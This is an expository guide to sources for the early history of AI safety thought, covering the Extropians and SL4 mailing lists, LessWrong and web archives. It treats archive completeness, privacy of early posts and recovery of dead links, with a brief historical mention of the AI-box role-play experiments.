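# Mailing lists, forums, blogs and web archives as sources for the history of AI safety

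## What the online record is and why historians of AI safety need it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People argued about its main ideas on email lists, blogs and web forums before the field had an academic literature, often years before the same arguments reached a book or journal. The online record of the field's early history consists of the surviving messages, posts and comments, along with the copies that volunteers and web archives have made.

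Some of those arguments were already under way in September 1998 on the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to take humans past their present biological limits. Members were discussing the "singularity", the idea that smarter-than-human intelligence would bring change too fast and strange for people to foresee. Finney (1998) suggested that humans might be like ants next to such minds and still predict some of what they do. The economist Robin Hanson thought that progress in AI would take many small insights accumulated over years, and he contrasted this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, who expected a few big wins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, Hanson and Yudkowsky used a blog they shared to debate how fast AI would take off in November and December 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute later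 turned the posts into an ebook. A historian who starts from the ebook picks up the disagreement ten years after it appeared on the mailing list.

### The venues in order

The Extropians list began in 1991. The people behind it were Max More and T.O. Morrow, two graduate students who had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They then founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), though other accounts say 1991. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Most of them never met each other. Hughes counted thousands of subscribers over the list's first decade, and cited a poll from early 2002 in which more than 80% of respondents were male and more than half were under 30. Subscribers wrote about subjects ranging from cryonics to privately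 produced law. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announced a browsing tool in March 2026, reports about 130,000 surviving messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. It names Nick Bostrom, Wei Dai, Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Hanson and Yudkowsky among the notable members. After the old list ran into technical trouble, its members moved to a successor, extropy-chat. The tool covers 256,000 messages over 20 years across both lists, although the early archives have gaps.

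In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a narrower mailing list for people who wanted to work towards the singularity (*LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky 1999). He called the Extropians list its "original parent" and passed on a repeated complaint that the older list had too little discussion of what to do now. He then created SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale of how startling a future technology is. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* dates SL4 to "around 2001", but the first email in the archive is from 6 February 2000 and is better evidence. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010), the institute was at first essentially the SL4 list, with a small readership of futurists and a few researchers trying to build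 general AI.

SL4's messages assumed a lot of background knowledge. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky told newcomers that the list usually preferred advanced topics to the basics. A subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that one of the big topics was whether general AI would be safe or dangerous by default. The subscriber also names the prominent figures of the period but is unsure which of them were on the list. The archive can settle that for anyone who posted, but a subscriber who only read would leave no trace in it.

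Overcoming Bias, a group blog, opened in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. An early copy of its front page lists 21 contributors, several of whom, such as Bostrom and Hal Finney, had been on the Extropians list. The blog published finished essays with comments underneath, rather than the chains of replies found on a mailing list. Yudkowsky wrote almost daily on reasoning, probability, ethics and AI, and those essays became known as the Sequences, which exist in several editions.

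They also supplied the initial content for LessWrong, a forum where any registered user can post and readers vote on posts and comments. Some sources date its launch to February 2009 and others to March. Both dates are defensible, since a test version went live on 26 February and ordinary users could post from 5 March. A year later, in *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) explained to members of his own mailing list why he now spent most of his time on LessWrong. He cited the voting, the fairly strict standards of clarity to which members held each other, and the threaded comments, which made arguments easier to follow. He added that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the site and that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" it.

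Activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, according to the EA Forum's wiki. Yudkowsky had turned to fiction, and Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, had moved to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. A team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site on new software in 2017, as *A Brief History of LessWrong* recounts. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. For the years between the decline and the relaunch, historians need to study personal blogs at least as closely as the forum.

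Two related forums came out of the same circles. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum, which opened in 2014 and serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The forum's users write about priorities, grants and careers as well as AI. The LessWrong team runs the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and is for technical research. Fewer people can post there, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

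Personal sites and wikis supplement these sources. Hanson kept the 1998 singularity discussion on his university pages, along with the *Observer* article. Bostrom's site has a slightly edited 2011 reprint of *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005). Wiki users summarise what others wrote elsewhere. For example, pedrochaves condensed a series of LessWrong posts into the article *History of AI Risk Thought*. Such an article is convenient, but it is no better as evidence about the 1990s than the posts it summarises.

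### How each kind of site stores text

A mailing list is a program that sends every subscriber a copy of each email it receives. Authors can't change a message once it has gone out. Each copy begins with a header that gives the sender, date, subject and a message identifier. Replies usually quoted the message they answered, with a ">" before each line, so part of a lost email may survive in the replies. Some emails also survive on other lists. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded an Extropians notice to the cryptography list Cypherpunks, whose archive still has it.

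To put a mailing list's emails on the web, someone runs them through a program such as hypermail, which makes a page for each message. Different people can do this at different times, so a message can survive in several copies. In *Re: Looking for an archive*, Brian Atkins (2001) asked the Extropians list for an archive going back through 1996. One surviving copy of his message comes from a run of hypermail in May 2001, and another is in a set of pages from November 2002. Scholars who study texts call each surviving copy a witness. If two witnesses differ on a message's text, at least one contains an error. If they match, the match is stronger evidence when neither derives from the other. A copy of a whole archive or site at another address is called a mirror.

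In October 2000, one mailing-list subscriber told the others, in capitals, to give up the "stone-axe" of email and use the Extropy Institute's web forum. Samantha Atkins (2000) replied in *Re: A plea for restraint* that the forum's software was even more primitive than email at handling mail.

Unlike a mailing list, a threaded forum stores each post and comment as a database entry, with its author, time, score and the comment it replies to, and builds a page from those entries whenever a reader requests one. The score, which LessWrong calls karma, comes from votes and can change for years. Authors can also edit the text years later. A blog also keeps its posts in a database, but it usually has far fewer authors, and readers usually see only the latest version. Wikis, by contrast, keep a public history of edits. For instance, the edit history of the EA Forum's article on LessWrong shows an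 editor replacing "June" with "July" in a sentence about funding.

A web archive stores copies of web pages, not the databases behind them. Its crawler, a program that visits web addresses, requests a page and saves what it receives, along with the time. These saved copies are called snapshots, and the largest public collection is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Snapshots matter because web addresses can stop working (link rot) or keep working but show different content (content drift). But modern forums often use JavaScript to assemble the page in the reader's browser, and a crawler that doesn't run the JavaScript may save almost nothing. For example, one stored copy of *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 post, from the Alignment Forum's address contains only the title, a login link and a notice to turn on JavaScript.

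The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has kept a better copy of that post on its own site. It is a printout of the LessWrong page, and it combines material from several dates. The post is from March 2012, its author corrected a link in April 2012, the comments run into 2014, and the sidebar lists discussions from the last days of May 2016, when someone saved the page. The karma beside each comment is also the 2016 figure, so it doesn't show how readers voted in the first week.

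### The argument over whether to write this history

In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, set out a timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993. The day after the post appeared, Wei Dai commented that he wasn't sure it had been worth the time. He thought most people on LessWrong had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had an idea did little to help anyone decide what to do now.

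Muehlhauser answered the same day that his assistants had done most of the work. He said the history gives people a more accurate picture of how the ideas developed and how many people were involved, which should reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and the habit of revering whoever happens to deliver good information. He said it should also help predict how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. There had also been a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere, but he conceded that he hadn't found one.

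After that concession, the case rests on hero worship and independence. The evidence on hero worship is thin and mixed. One reader commented on a companion post, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, that the history had reduced their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20% to 40%, though they probably didn't mean the figure too seriously. Others thought the post encouraged hero worship. They complained that it described living colleagues in the tone of a high-school history textbook, when people already accused the community of worshipping Yudkowsky.

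Independent discovery is a better argument, but a timeline alone can't prove it. Muehlhauser's timeline has two entries for 1966, a novel by Dennis Feltham Jones and a work by Cade, that both describe rival powers racing to build a machine that ends up in control. The two writers seem to have had the idea separately, but to establish that, a historian would need to know whether either had read the other, or whether both had read the same other source. Independent discovery is harder to claim on a mailing list, because every subscriber received the same messages, but the dated archive lets historians check what had already been sent before a given person wrote. Muehlhauser stopped at 1993, just as much of the discussion was moving to the Extropians list, where he believed many ideas later developed by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had first come up.

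Selection can also distort the record. A reader commenting on *AI Risk & Opportunity* called its timeline cherry-picked because it left out the many qualified people who doubted the whole idea. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticised it before 1993, the reader replied that people seldom write criticism of an idea before it becomes popular. If so, a history based on early texts will make early agreement look wider than it was, however carefully the historian collects them.

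A week after doubting the value of the exercise, Dai put a mirror of the Extropians archive online so that search engines could find it.

People now dispute this history, which gives the record a use that neither man mentioned. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's 2024 argument that AI safety's intellectual roots lie in a second wave of eugenics, by way of transhumanism, Extropianism and several related ideologies. The record contains evidence both for and against this. Some people on the Extropians list clearly went on to take part in later AI safety venues. But Hughes, who was unsympathetic to the list's politics, reported in 2002 that its members generally dismissed catastrophic risks from new technology as easy to fix or worth taking. On that evidence, the list passed on people and vocabulary to AI safety more clearly than it passed on the worry about catastrophe.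 Academic historians have also begun to study this history. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), whose title quotes an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996, distinguishes three pictures of the posthuman future in mainly American sources since the 1960s.

### Two questions to ask of any text

Historians call the testing of evidence source criticism. For online texts, this means asking whether a text is what it appears to be and what it is evidence of.

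To find out whether a text is what it appears to be, historians check its date, author and wording, and whether anything is missing. A text can mislead even when nobody meant to deceive. One of Finney's messages in the 1998 discussion has a header dated 7 September, but he notes at the top that he is reposting something he sent on 21 July. Vinge's contribution reached the list through Hanson, so its message identifier ends in the Berkeley domain that Hanson used for email. On forums, many people write and build a reputation under a pseudonym, a lasting name other than their legal one.

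A text that passes all these checks may still not show what its author believed, because the author may have been joking or briefly trying out an idea. Some authors later attach an obsolescence notice, a statement that an old text no longer gives their views. The notice is evidence of their views when they added it, but it doesn't settle what they believed when they wrote the text. A single message also can't show how common a view was. To learn that, a historian needs a corpus, a body of texts collected and formatted for searching and counting, and needs to know what the collector left out.

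On 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) sent the Extropians mailing list a short email titled *History of ExI and Foresight?*. He asked how the Extropy Institute, the Foresight Institute (a nanotechnology group) and similar bodies had started: who founded them, where the first money came from, and when they became nonprofits. He wrote that readers could guess why he wanted to know, and asked them not to take it as a promise. A web archive of the list preserves the message with a full name, an email address and a time to the second. Nothing about it looks wrong, but a careful historian would still look for another source to confirm it.

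A later account starts the story of the Singularity Institute in May 2000, when Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel discussed the idea at a Foresight gathering. The email shows that Yudkowsky was interested in founding an organization of this kind at least eight months earlier, though he took care to say that he hadn't decided to do it.

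## Finding the early mailing list archives and judging what is missing

Yudkowsky's email of September 1999 is on the web today because the Extropians list moved to a new server in July 1996, where its new administrator, David McFadzean, ran a public archive. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, told subscribers on 25 July that their posts were now appearing in the archive. The list was about five years old by then, and the public copies contain nothing from those years except what people later quoted or reposted.

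### Copies of the Extropians list

Five collections hold most of what a reader can find online.

| Collection | Who made it | Period | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| lucifer.com archive | David McFadzean | From 25 July 1996 | The original web archive, made with hypermail |
| Dai's mirror | Wei Dai, in 2012 | From 1996; end date uncertain | Copied from lucifer.com and hosted on GitHub |
| diyhpl.us copy | The site of that name | From 1996 | Pages from hypermail runs in May 2001, November 2002 and January 2003 |
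| "Extropians" repository on GitHub | Volunteers | 1996 to 2003 | Open to new contributors |
| extropy-chat archive | Extropy Institute | From October 2003 | Covers the successor list, which is still active |

*The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, published in Giulio Prisco's newsletter Turing Church, gives the dates for the GitHub repository and for extropy-chat. Prisco joined the list in the 1990s. Dai made his mirror because lucifer.com used a robots.txt file, which contains instructions for crawlers, to keep search engines out. Before the mirror existed, someone could search Google for a sentence from the list, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that nobody had written it.

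All the copies of the old list seem to come from McFadzean's archive. If his server failed to save a message, Dai's mirror won't have it either, so agreement between the copies is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

The diyhpl.us copy gives its pages running numbers, which allow a rough check on the total of about 130,000 surviving messages. Yudkowsky's chat notice of 8 February 2002 is page number 101383. If the numbering is continuous from July 1996, the list averaged about 1,500 messages a month over that period, close to the 1,633 in that copy's folder for August 2000.

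The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the gap between the old list and its successor. A longtime subscriber wrote in 2026 that extropy-chat begins about a year and a half after Dai's mirror ends, which would put the end of the mirror around April 2002. But at 1,500 messages a month, the old list would have had only about 104,000 messages by then, and it would not have reached 130,000 until roughly the autumn of 2003. So the gap may be much shorter than the subscriber remembered, at least in the fullest copy. This estimate assumes steady traffic and unbroken numbering, and neither is certain. A historian could settle the question by checking the last message in each copy of the old list, though pages that hypermail generated in January 2003 can't help with later months.

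The extropy-chat archive also numbers its messages. *ANNOUNCE* (Vita-More, 2006), sent on 3 May 2006 about the future of the Extropy Institute, is number 26625. That implies an average of about 860 messages a month since October 2003, little more than half the earlier rate. The list may have become less active, or the archive may have missed messages. The numbers don't show which, because an archive program numbers only the messages it receives.

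### SL4 and the lists before it

Some Extropians had started smaller lists before Yudkowsky did. In *Singularity mailing list*, a thread from September 1998, one subscriber announced a list about "superintelligence" and how to achieve it. Another pointed to transtopia, a list for practical ways to prepare for the singularity and survive it. OneList hosted both lists. They are worth trying to find, since an argument that seems to start on SL4 may have started on one of them.

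Yudkowsky put his Singularitarian list on the same service. He announced it on 5 April 1999 and set the launch for 11 April, although the page he included in the announcement gives "March 11th", which must be a slip. He approved each member himself. Members were to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential, so a public archive would have defeated the list's purpose. They were not to publish or quote such posts or discuss the ideas in them with friends, and Yudkowsky said he would remove anyone who did.

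Some of its content may have reached the Extropians list anyway. Four days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Singularitarians policy* that he was thinking of posting a weekly summary there, with names and proprietary ideas removed, but still had to raise the plan with the members. If he went ahead, the summaries should be in the Extropians archive from mid-April 1999, though searching for members' names won't find them.

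SL4 also began on OneList, in February 2000. One email sent to the OneList address that March survives inside a reply of 2 April 2000. The list's archive then moved at least once. In April 2001 an Extropians subscriber directed people to a copy on sysopmind.com, and by 2004 the list had its own domain, sl4.org. Old citations may therefore give a dead link for a message that still exists at another address.

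According to a chat page on the SL4 site from around 2004, sl4.org ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute and several other organizations, so one hardware fault could have interrupted both SL4 and extropy-chat. If messages on both lists drop off in the same week, a historian should suspect a server fault before concluding that members had lost interest.

### The 2011 proposal to close SL4

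By 2011 SL4 was nearly inactive. In March of that year Gwern, a pseudonymous writer active on LessWrong, suggested that the list formally close, and the response was mixed and muted. In a second email, he compared activity on several sites and estimated that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4. When he raised the matter on LessWrong, the discussion was mostly about what would happen to the old messages.

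One reader didn't mind the list closing but wanted the archive to stay online so that people could link to individual emails. The reader remembered Rolf Nelson first posting his "deterrence" idea there, and Justin Corwin reporting on his AI-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. One commenter thought the minor nuisance of subscribing to a mailing list had put readers off. Gwern replied that the repetition and the lack of moderation or links had been bigger problems for him, and suggested that someone compile the list's best emails.

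Another reader asked why the archive couldn't stay where it was, since it was just plain web pages and didn't need a working mailing list. Gwern replied that the domain name alone cost more than $8 a year. He wanted to keep things available until 2070, and he doubted that Yudkowsky would pay over $600 for that. He guessed that sl4.org would be gone by 2030 at the latest.

Dai proposed importing the messages into Google Groups, but he needed the raw mailbox file, a single file in which a mail program stores each email with its full header. His own only went back to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for the complete file a few years earlier and received no answer. Somebody had put a compressed copy of the website on Dropbox, dated 15 May 2011, but it was a scrape, made by a program that downloaded the finished web pages. To use it, Dai would have had to convert the pages back into emails. Someone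 did later convert the archive into one file.

A scrape preserves what people wrote but loses some evidence of how the emails travelled. Hypermail pages usually show the sender, date and subject. A mailbox file also has identifiers for each message and the one it answers, and often lists the servers that passed the message along. These details help historians match replies to the emails they answer and notice when a computer's clock was wrong.

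The Internet Archive had a copy of the SL4 pages up to February 2009. Dai also hosts a mirror, whose pages hypermail last generated on 17 July 2013, two years after the closure debate. A citation should give the email's sender, date and subject, so that a reader can find it in the mirror even if sl4.org changes or goes offline before 2030.

### When the Extropians list stopped being private

In 2012 Muehlhauser published the posts he could find from 1998 onward. He said that subscribers had agreed to keep earlier discussions private, and that getting everyone's permission would be nearly impossible. Dai then noticed that the lucifer.com archive also had posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why these were supposed to be private. The answer affects how a historian can use those two years of messages, which include the 1996 email for which Bostrom later apologised.

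According to its own messages, the list stopped being private in the summer of 1996. On 2 August, Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, told a subscriber that the "former list" had been private and that people had always needed the author's permission to forward a post. Freeman added that anyone who published its archive would have to get permission from "a ton of people" or take the blame for not getting it. More, the president of the Extropy Institute, replied the next day that the list "has always been private, but now it's not".

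In October 1996 McFadzean posted the welcome message that the list's software sent to new subscribers. It warned them that others might forward their writing and that their posts would appear in a publicly accessible archive, and it said that staying subscribed meant accepting the rules. Someone who joined after that and posted in 1997 had no promise of confidentiality, even if they never read the message carefully.

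Two later versions of the rules are less useful. Mike C. (1997), in *Meta*, reposted the numbered rules in April 1997, and they include no request for confidentiality. However, his copy leaves out the introduction, which had contained the warning about the archive. Burch (1998), in *META*, introduced new rules in August 1998 and recalled that the list had been open only to Extropy Institute members and other paying subscribers until it changed servers "a little over three years ago". That would be about mid-1995, a year before the messages More and Freeman wrote during the change. The fee may have ended before the archive opened, or Burch may have been wrong by a year. The 1996 messages are better evidence of when the archive opened.

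Burch and Freeman also mean somewhat different things by "private". A list can restrict who joins without asking members to keep its contents secret, or it can let anyone join but forbid forwarding. The early Extropians list seems to have restricted both membership and forwarding.

None of these messages explains where Muehlhauser got the year 1998. He may have inferred it from the files he had found, but that is a guess. The evidence supports treating posts from 25 July 1996 onward as public when written and earlier posts as private.

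People who were there gave different reasons for the old policy. Freeman thought it had let subscribers speak without their employers finding out, and More agreed that this was one consideration. Freeman also suspected that someone had once tried to sell the list's archives on AMIX, an early information marketplace, but More didn't remember this. A subscriber writing in June 2000 thought the main concern had been public relations, because people would censor themselves if they expected their words to be used against them later. If so, the missing messages probably include some of the frankest ones, and the surviving archive may make the list look more cautious than it was in its first five years.

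### Whether the early messages still exist

More's statements about the early messages appear to contradict each other. On 3 August 1996 he wrote that there was "no archive for the first five years of the list". In June 1999 Yudkowsky was horrified to hear that nobody had archived those years, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, writing that he had practically everything since the list began in 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of other people had it too.

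In 1996 he probably meant a public archive. Other evidence supports this. Finney wrote in August 1996 that he had joined in August 1991, that he had been rereading very old posts that day, and that he had his own archives. The subscriber who wrote in June 2000 guessed that some people had broken the agreement by keeping partial archives, but that these might have disappeared since. Turing Church quotes Finney as saying in 2006 that much of the early discussion had "been lost" and that it might never be possible to reconstruct it. He may have lost his own copy by then, or he may have meant that the messages were lost to the public.

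There is good evidence that private individuals had copies of the early messages in 1999, and none that anyone has destroyed them all. A historian should ask Max More before writing that the messages are gone. Finney died in 2014, but his copy may survive among his files. Anyone who finds a copy still has to deal with the promise under which people wrote the messages.

The early messages could also correct the history of the group's ideas. Finney found an old version of the Extropian Principles, More's statement of what the group stood for. It lacked "Intelligent Technology" and "Spontaneous Order", two of the five principles in the 1996 version, and had "Cooperative Diversity" instead. Someone with only the public archive would see "Spontaneous Order", the principle most closely tied to free markets, from the archive's first day and might assume it had always been there.

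Some early messages may be in the public archive under later dates, because Max More encouraged old subscribers to repost their most significant writing, as long as they quoted other people only with consent. Finney said he might do so the next day. Searching the archive for "repost" is a quick way to look for these messages. Any that turn up will be a biased sample, since each author chose what to repost.

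### Traces in other places

Messages from the private years sometimes reached other lists. The notice that Wilson forwarded to Cypherpunks in June 1994 contains statistics for the Extropians list, dated 23 May to 3 June. They cover 24 messages from 21 people, totalling 61,156 bytes. The notice also lists the ten most frequent posters and the ten who wrote the most text. An address in More's name accounts for the most text, 18% of the total.

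The figures are consistent with each other, with daily counts that add up to 24 messages and daily volumes that add up to 61,156 bytes. But the dates cover twelve days, and the program divided by seven to get its daily averages. Also oddly, three people posted twice and eighteen posted once, which doesn't look like a list where people argue back and forth. Wilson accepted the figures and joked that the list had become quiet since one member left. It may have been a slow week, or the program may have counted only some of the messages. The notice is good evidence that particular people were posting in 1994, but it doesn't reliably show how busy the list normally was.

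Hanson's page on the singularity discussion of 6 to 19 September 1998 has a different weakness. It contains 15 posts selected by Hanson, who had also organised the discussion. He had tried to keep everyone on Vinge's idea of the singularity. He declined to respond to Bostrom's analysis of nanotechnology and mind uploading because he thought Vinge had disavowed it, and said he should probably stop responding to Yudkowsky. Vinge then wrote that he hadn't dismissed Bostrom's scenario, and Hanson conceded that his attempt at a focused discussion had been a mistake. A reader who has only Hanson's page could easily underestimate how much the subscribers said about other routes to superhuman intelligence. The public archive covers September 1998, so the full discussion is available for comparison. Hanson's page is still useful as evidence because it gives message identifiers for most of the posts.

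The magazine *Extropy* covers the private years more fully. *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017) gathered most of the issues from 1988 to 1996. The institute's own website was slow and broken at the time. A commenter, PhilGoetz, later said he had scanned issues 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 16 and 17, which left only the second missing. Nine months later, another commenter noticed that the scans still weren't online and offered to host them, but got no reply. Turing Church now reports scans of all 17 issues, but the text of some isn't searchable yet, so a historian has to read those issues to establish that they don't mention a topic.

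The magazine's editors chose what to print, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary subscribers thought. It is better for establishing that an idea was circulating by a certain date. If an argument appears in a 1993 issue and again in a 1997 email, it didn't originate in the email.

### Testing an archive for completeness

A hypermail index doesn't show when a message is missing, because the program builds the index from the messages it has. The tests below can detect some losses and give a rough estimate of how many messages are missing.

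Monthly counts are the best place to start when checking for missing messages. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000 in the diyhpl.us copy, lists 1,633 messages. A researcher can compare this figure with the number of message pages that open, then with the same month in another copy, and then with neighbouring months. Messages should be assigned to months by folder, because wrong dates in some headers make this index run from July 1996 to February 2036. Subscribers were evidently having problems with delivery that month, since the subject lines include "META: Am I getting through?" and "META: Recent posts are not Duplicates". Other subject lines refer to numbered digests, which were emails that bundled many messages together. If a subscriber has kept a run of digests, they provide another count.

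The next step is to look for orphaned replies, which answer messages that the archive doesn't have. A researcher can take a random sample of replies from the period and search the archive for the text that each one quotes. Searching by subject line isn't enough, because people changed subject lines. Freeman, for example, retitled his message about the private years, which began as a reply in a thread called "is there an archive for the extropians?" If 10 replies in a sample of 200 have no parent, the best estimate is that 5% of the answered messages are missing, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%.

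This estimate leaves out messages that nobody answered, which may have been more likely to go missing unnoticed. Some apparent orphans aren't losses, because a reply could quote a personal email, a post from another forum or, in August 1996, a message from the private list. Apparent orphans therefore need to be checked by hand before they are counted. A real orphan can also preserve some of the missing text. The April 2000 reply on SL4 quotes a whole newspaper article that another subscriber had sent three weeks earlier, so very little would be lost if the original disappeared.

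The strongest test compares the archive with a copy that someone made independently. Suppose a subscriber's mailbox has 500 messages from one month and the archive has 475 of them. The archive then probably has about 95% of that month's messages. If it has 1,520 in total, the list probably carried about 1,600:

$$N \approx \frac{1{,}520 \times 500}{475} = 1{,}600$$

The calculation assumes that the subscriber was no more likely to keep a message if the archive also had it. It fails completely for lucifer.com and Dai's mirror, because the two would match almost perfectly and the estimated loss would be zero however many messages McFadzean's server had missed. It also fails if the subscriber kept only interesting emails. Dai's personal SL4 mailbox, which starts in 2002, would be a much better choice.

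Historians can run a smaller test of the same kind with messages sent to several lists at once. Bill Hibbard's university web pages preserve an email that Yudkowsky sent to SL4 on 12 June 2006, with copies to the World Transhumanist Association's list, extropy-chat and a list on general AI. It should be in all four archives. If one lacks it, either the message was lost or a moderator excluded it.

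Archive copies can display the same email differently. One version of *Singularitarians policy* gives the time as 17:40:35 in US Mountain Daylight Time, and another gives 18:40:35 in a zone five hours behind Greenwich. These are the same moment, but a program that compares the times as text would count two emails. Web addresses can also be missing from one copy. In one text of the Singularitarian announcement, the request to bookmark a page has no address after it, while another text has the full address. The archive may have dropped the address, or the text-extraction software may have removed it, so it is worth checking the original page before deciding that the copies differ.

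How much missing messages matter depends on the claim. If 5% of a month's messages are missing, a count of how often people mentioned nanotechnology will barely change, but a single missing email can overturn a claim that someone was the first to make an argument. For the Extropians list, any such claim about an idea that was already around in 1996 could also be overturned by five years of messages that More said he had but the public has never seen.

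## Recovering pages whose links no longer work

Older links to the SL4 archive point to the wrong address because the archive moved from sysopmind.com to sl4.org. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians list on 6 July about two tests in which he had played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. He linked to seven SL4 messages at sysopmind.com for the details and to a page of suggested rules, but all eight links are now dead.

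Those messages matter because people have doubted that the experiments took place. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a user called gambler1650 asked whether there was any evidence that they had happened, and suspected that the AI and the "gatekeeper" guarding it might have been one person with two accounts. The SL4 messages include emails from both gatekeepers, one of whom was David McFadzean, who ran the Extropians archive. The emails can't show what either man said in the private chats, but they are the best evidence that the chats happened.

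Links fail in four main ways, and each calls for a different search. If a domain has died, as sysopmind.com has, the text may have moved to another one. If a site has changed its address scheme, it probably still has the text, and its index or search box is the place to start. When a whole platform closes, volunteers may have copied it. Content drift, in which the text at an address changes over time, is the hardest failure to notice because the page still loads without an error. Some sites also redirect all old addresses to the home page, so link-checking software may report a dead link as working.

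### How often links fail

For *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled pages from each year from 2013 to 2023 in Common Crawl, a public collection of crawled web pages, and tried to open them. By October 2023 a quarter of the pages had gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. Most of the missing pages were on sites that still worked. The researchers also tested the links on pages that were still online. According to a summary by the ISSN International Centre (2024), 23% of news pages and 21% of government pages had broken links, and 54% of Wikipedia pages had at least one dead link among their references.

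Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021), in *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, used data from the New York Times to study links in its articles from 1996 to mid-2019. According to the totals quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Collective and Rotting Hallucination That Is the Internet*, 553,693 articles had 2,283,445 links to other sites, and 72% of the links went to a specific page rather than a home page. A quarter of those specific links were dead. The Verge's report on the research says that 6% of links from 2018 were dead, compared with 72% of those from 1998.

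These figures are easier to compare as yearly rates. If 62% of pages survive for ten years and the same share fails each year, that share is

$$r = 1 - 0.62^{1/10} \approx 0.047$$

or just under 5%. The Times links from 1998 work out at between 5% and 6% a year. So do the links on Pinboard, a bookmarking site, where a quarter were dead after five years, as Gwern reports in *Archiving URLs*. Some studies found much faster losses. One that Gwern cites, from 2003, found that about one link in 200 disappeared each week, which comes to about 23% a year.

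An average failure rate is a poor guide to any particular set of links, because links to the same site tend to fail together. If 5% of working links fail each year, about 29% of links from 2002 should still work in 2026. That would be two of Yudkowsky's seven, but none of them works because all seven depended on one domain.

The Pew and Times figures also leave out pages that load but have changed. A 2014 study found that nearly half the links in US Supreme Court opinions led to changed or missing content, as some of its researchers recalled in the Columbia Journalism Review.

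Estimates of how much a web archive can recover vary widely. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, a follow-up to the Pew study, reports that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the dead pages. Gwern cites someone who found that 91% of his bookmarks from 1997 were dead, and that about half of those were available in places like the Internet Archive. People bookmark pages they care about, and crawlers may be more likely to archive those pages. If so, a well-known essay on AI risk is more likely to be recoverable than a random page.

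None of these studies gives a rate of dead links for LessWrong or another AI safety site. A researcher could get a useful estimate by checking 200 randomly chosen outgoing links in posts from a single year. If a quarter were dead, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

### Matching the seven SL4 messages

The dead addresses are a good place to start, because they give each message's number and the year and month of its folder. The addresses for Yudkowsky's first experiment, which he ran in March 2002, end in message numbers 0079, 0083, 0087 and 0092, in folder 0203. Those for the second, which he ran in July 2002, end in 0066, 0068 and 0098, in folder 0207.

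In the Eclipse Phase thread, a user called Arenamontanus linked to an sl4.org message about the second experiment. The folder is again 0207, but the message number is 4935. The move seems to have kept the month folders but changed the message numbers. Numbering apparently restarted each month in the old archive, and it runs continuously in the new one. Replacing "sysopmind.com" with "sl4.org" in an old address therefore won't work.

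The next step is to find each message's sender and subject line. Yudkowsky's email to the Extropians names the participants but gives no subject lines. The reference notes of an unsigned web page, *AI-Box Experiment*, give both for four of the seven messages.

| Month | Sender | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | The "AI Box" experiment |
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Re: The "AI Box" experiment |
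| July 2002 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI-Box Experiment 2: Yudkowsky and McFadzean |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Re: AI-Box Experiment 2: Yudkowsky and McFadzean |

The notes label all four as chat logs, which must be a mistake because the participants had agreed to keep the conversations secret. The senders and subjects are still useful for searching.

Dates narrow the search for the three July messages. Yudkowsky linked to them on the evening of 6 July, so they must come from the first six days of the month. A historian can look for their subject lines in the sl4.org index for those days. The index still worked in August 2021, when a LessWrong user replying to *SL4 in more legible format* (Ngo, 2021) used it to download every message. If the index is no longer available, Dai's mirror has the same emails.

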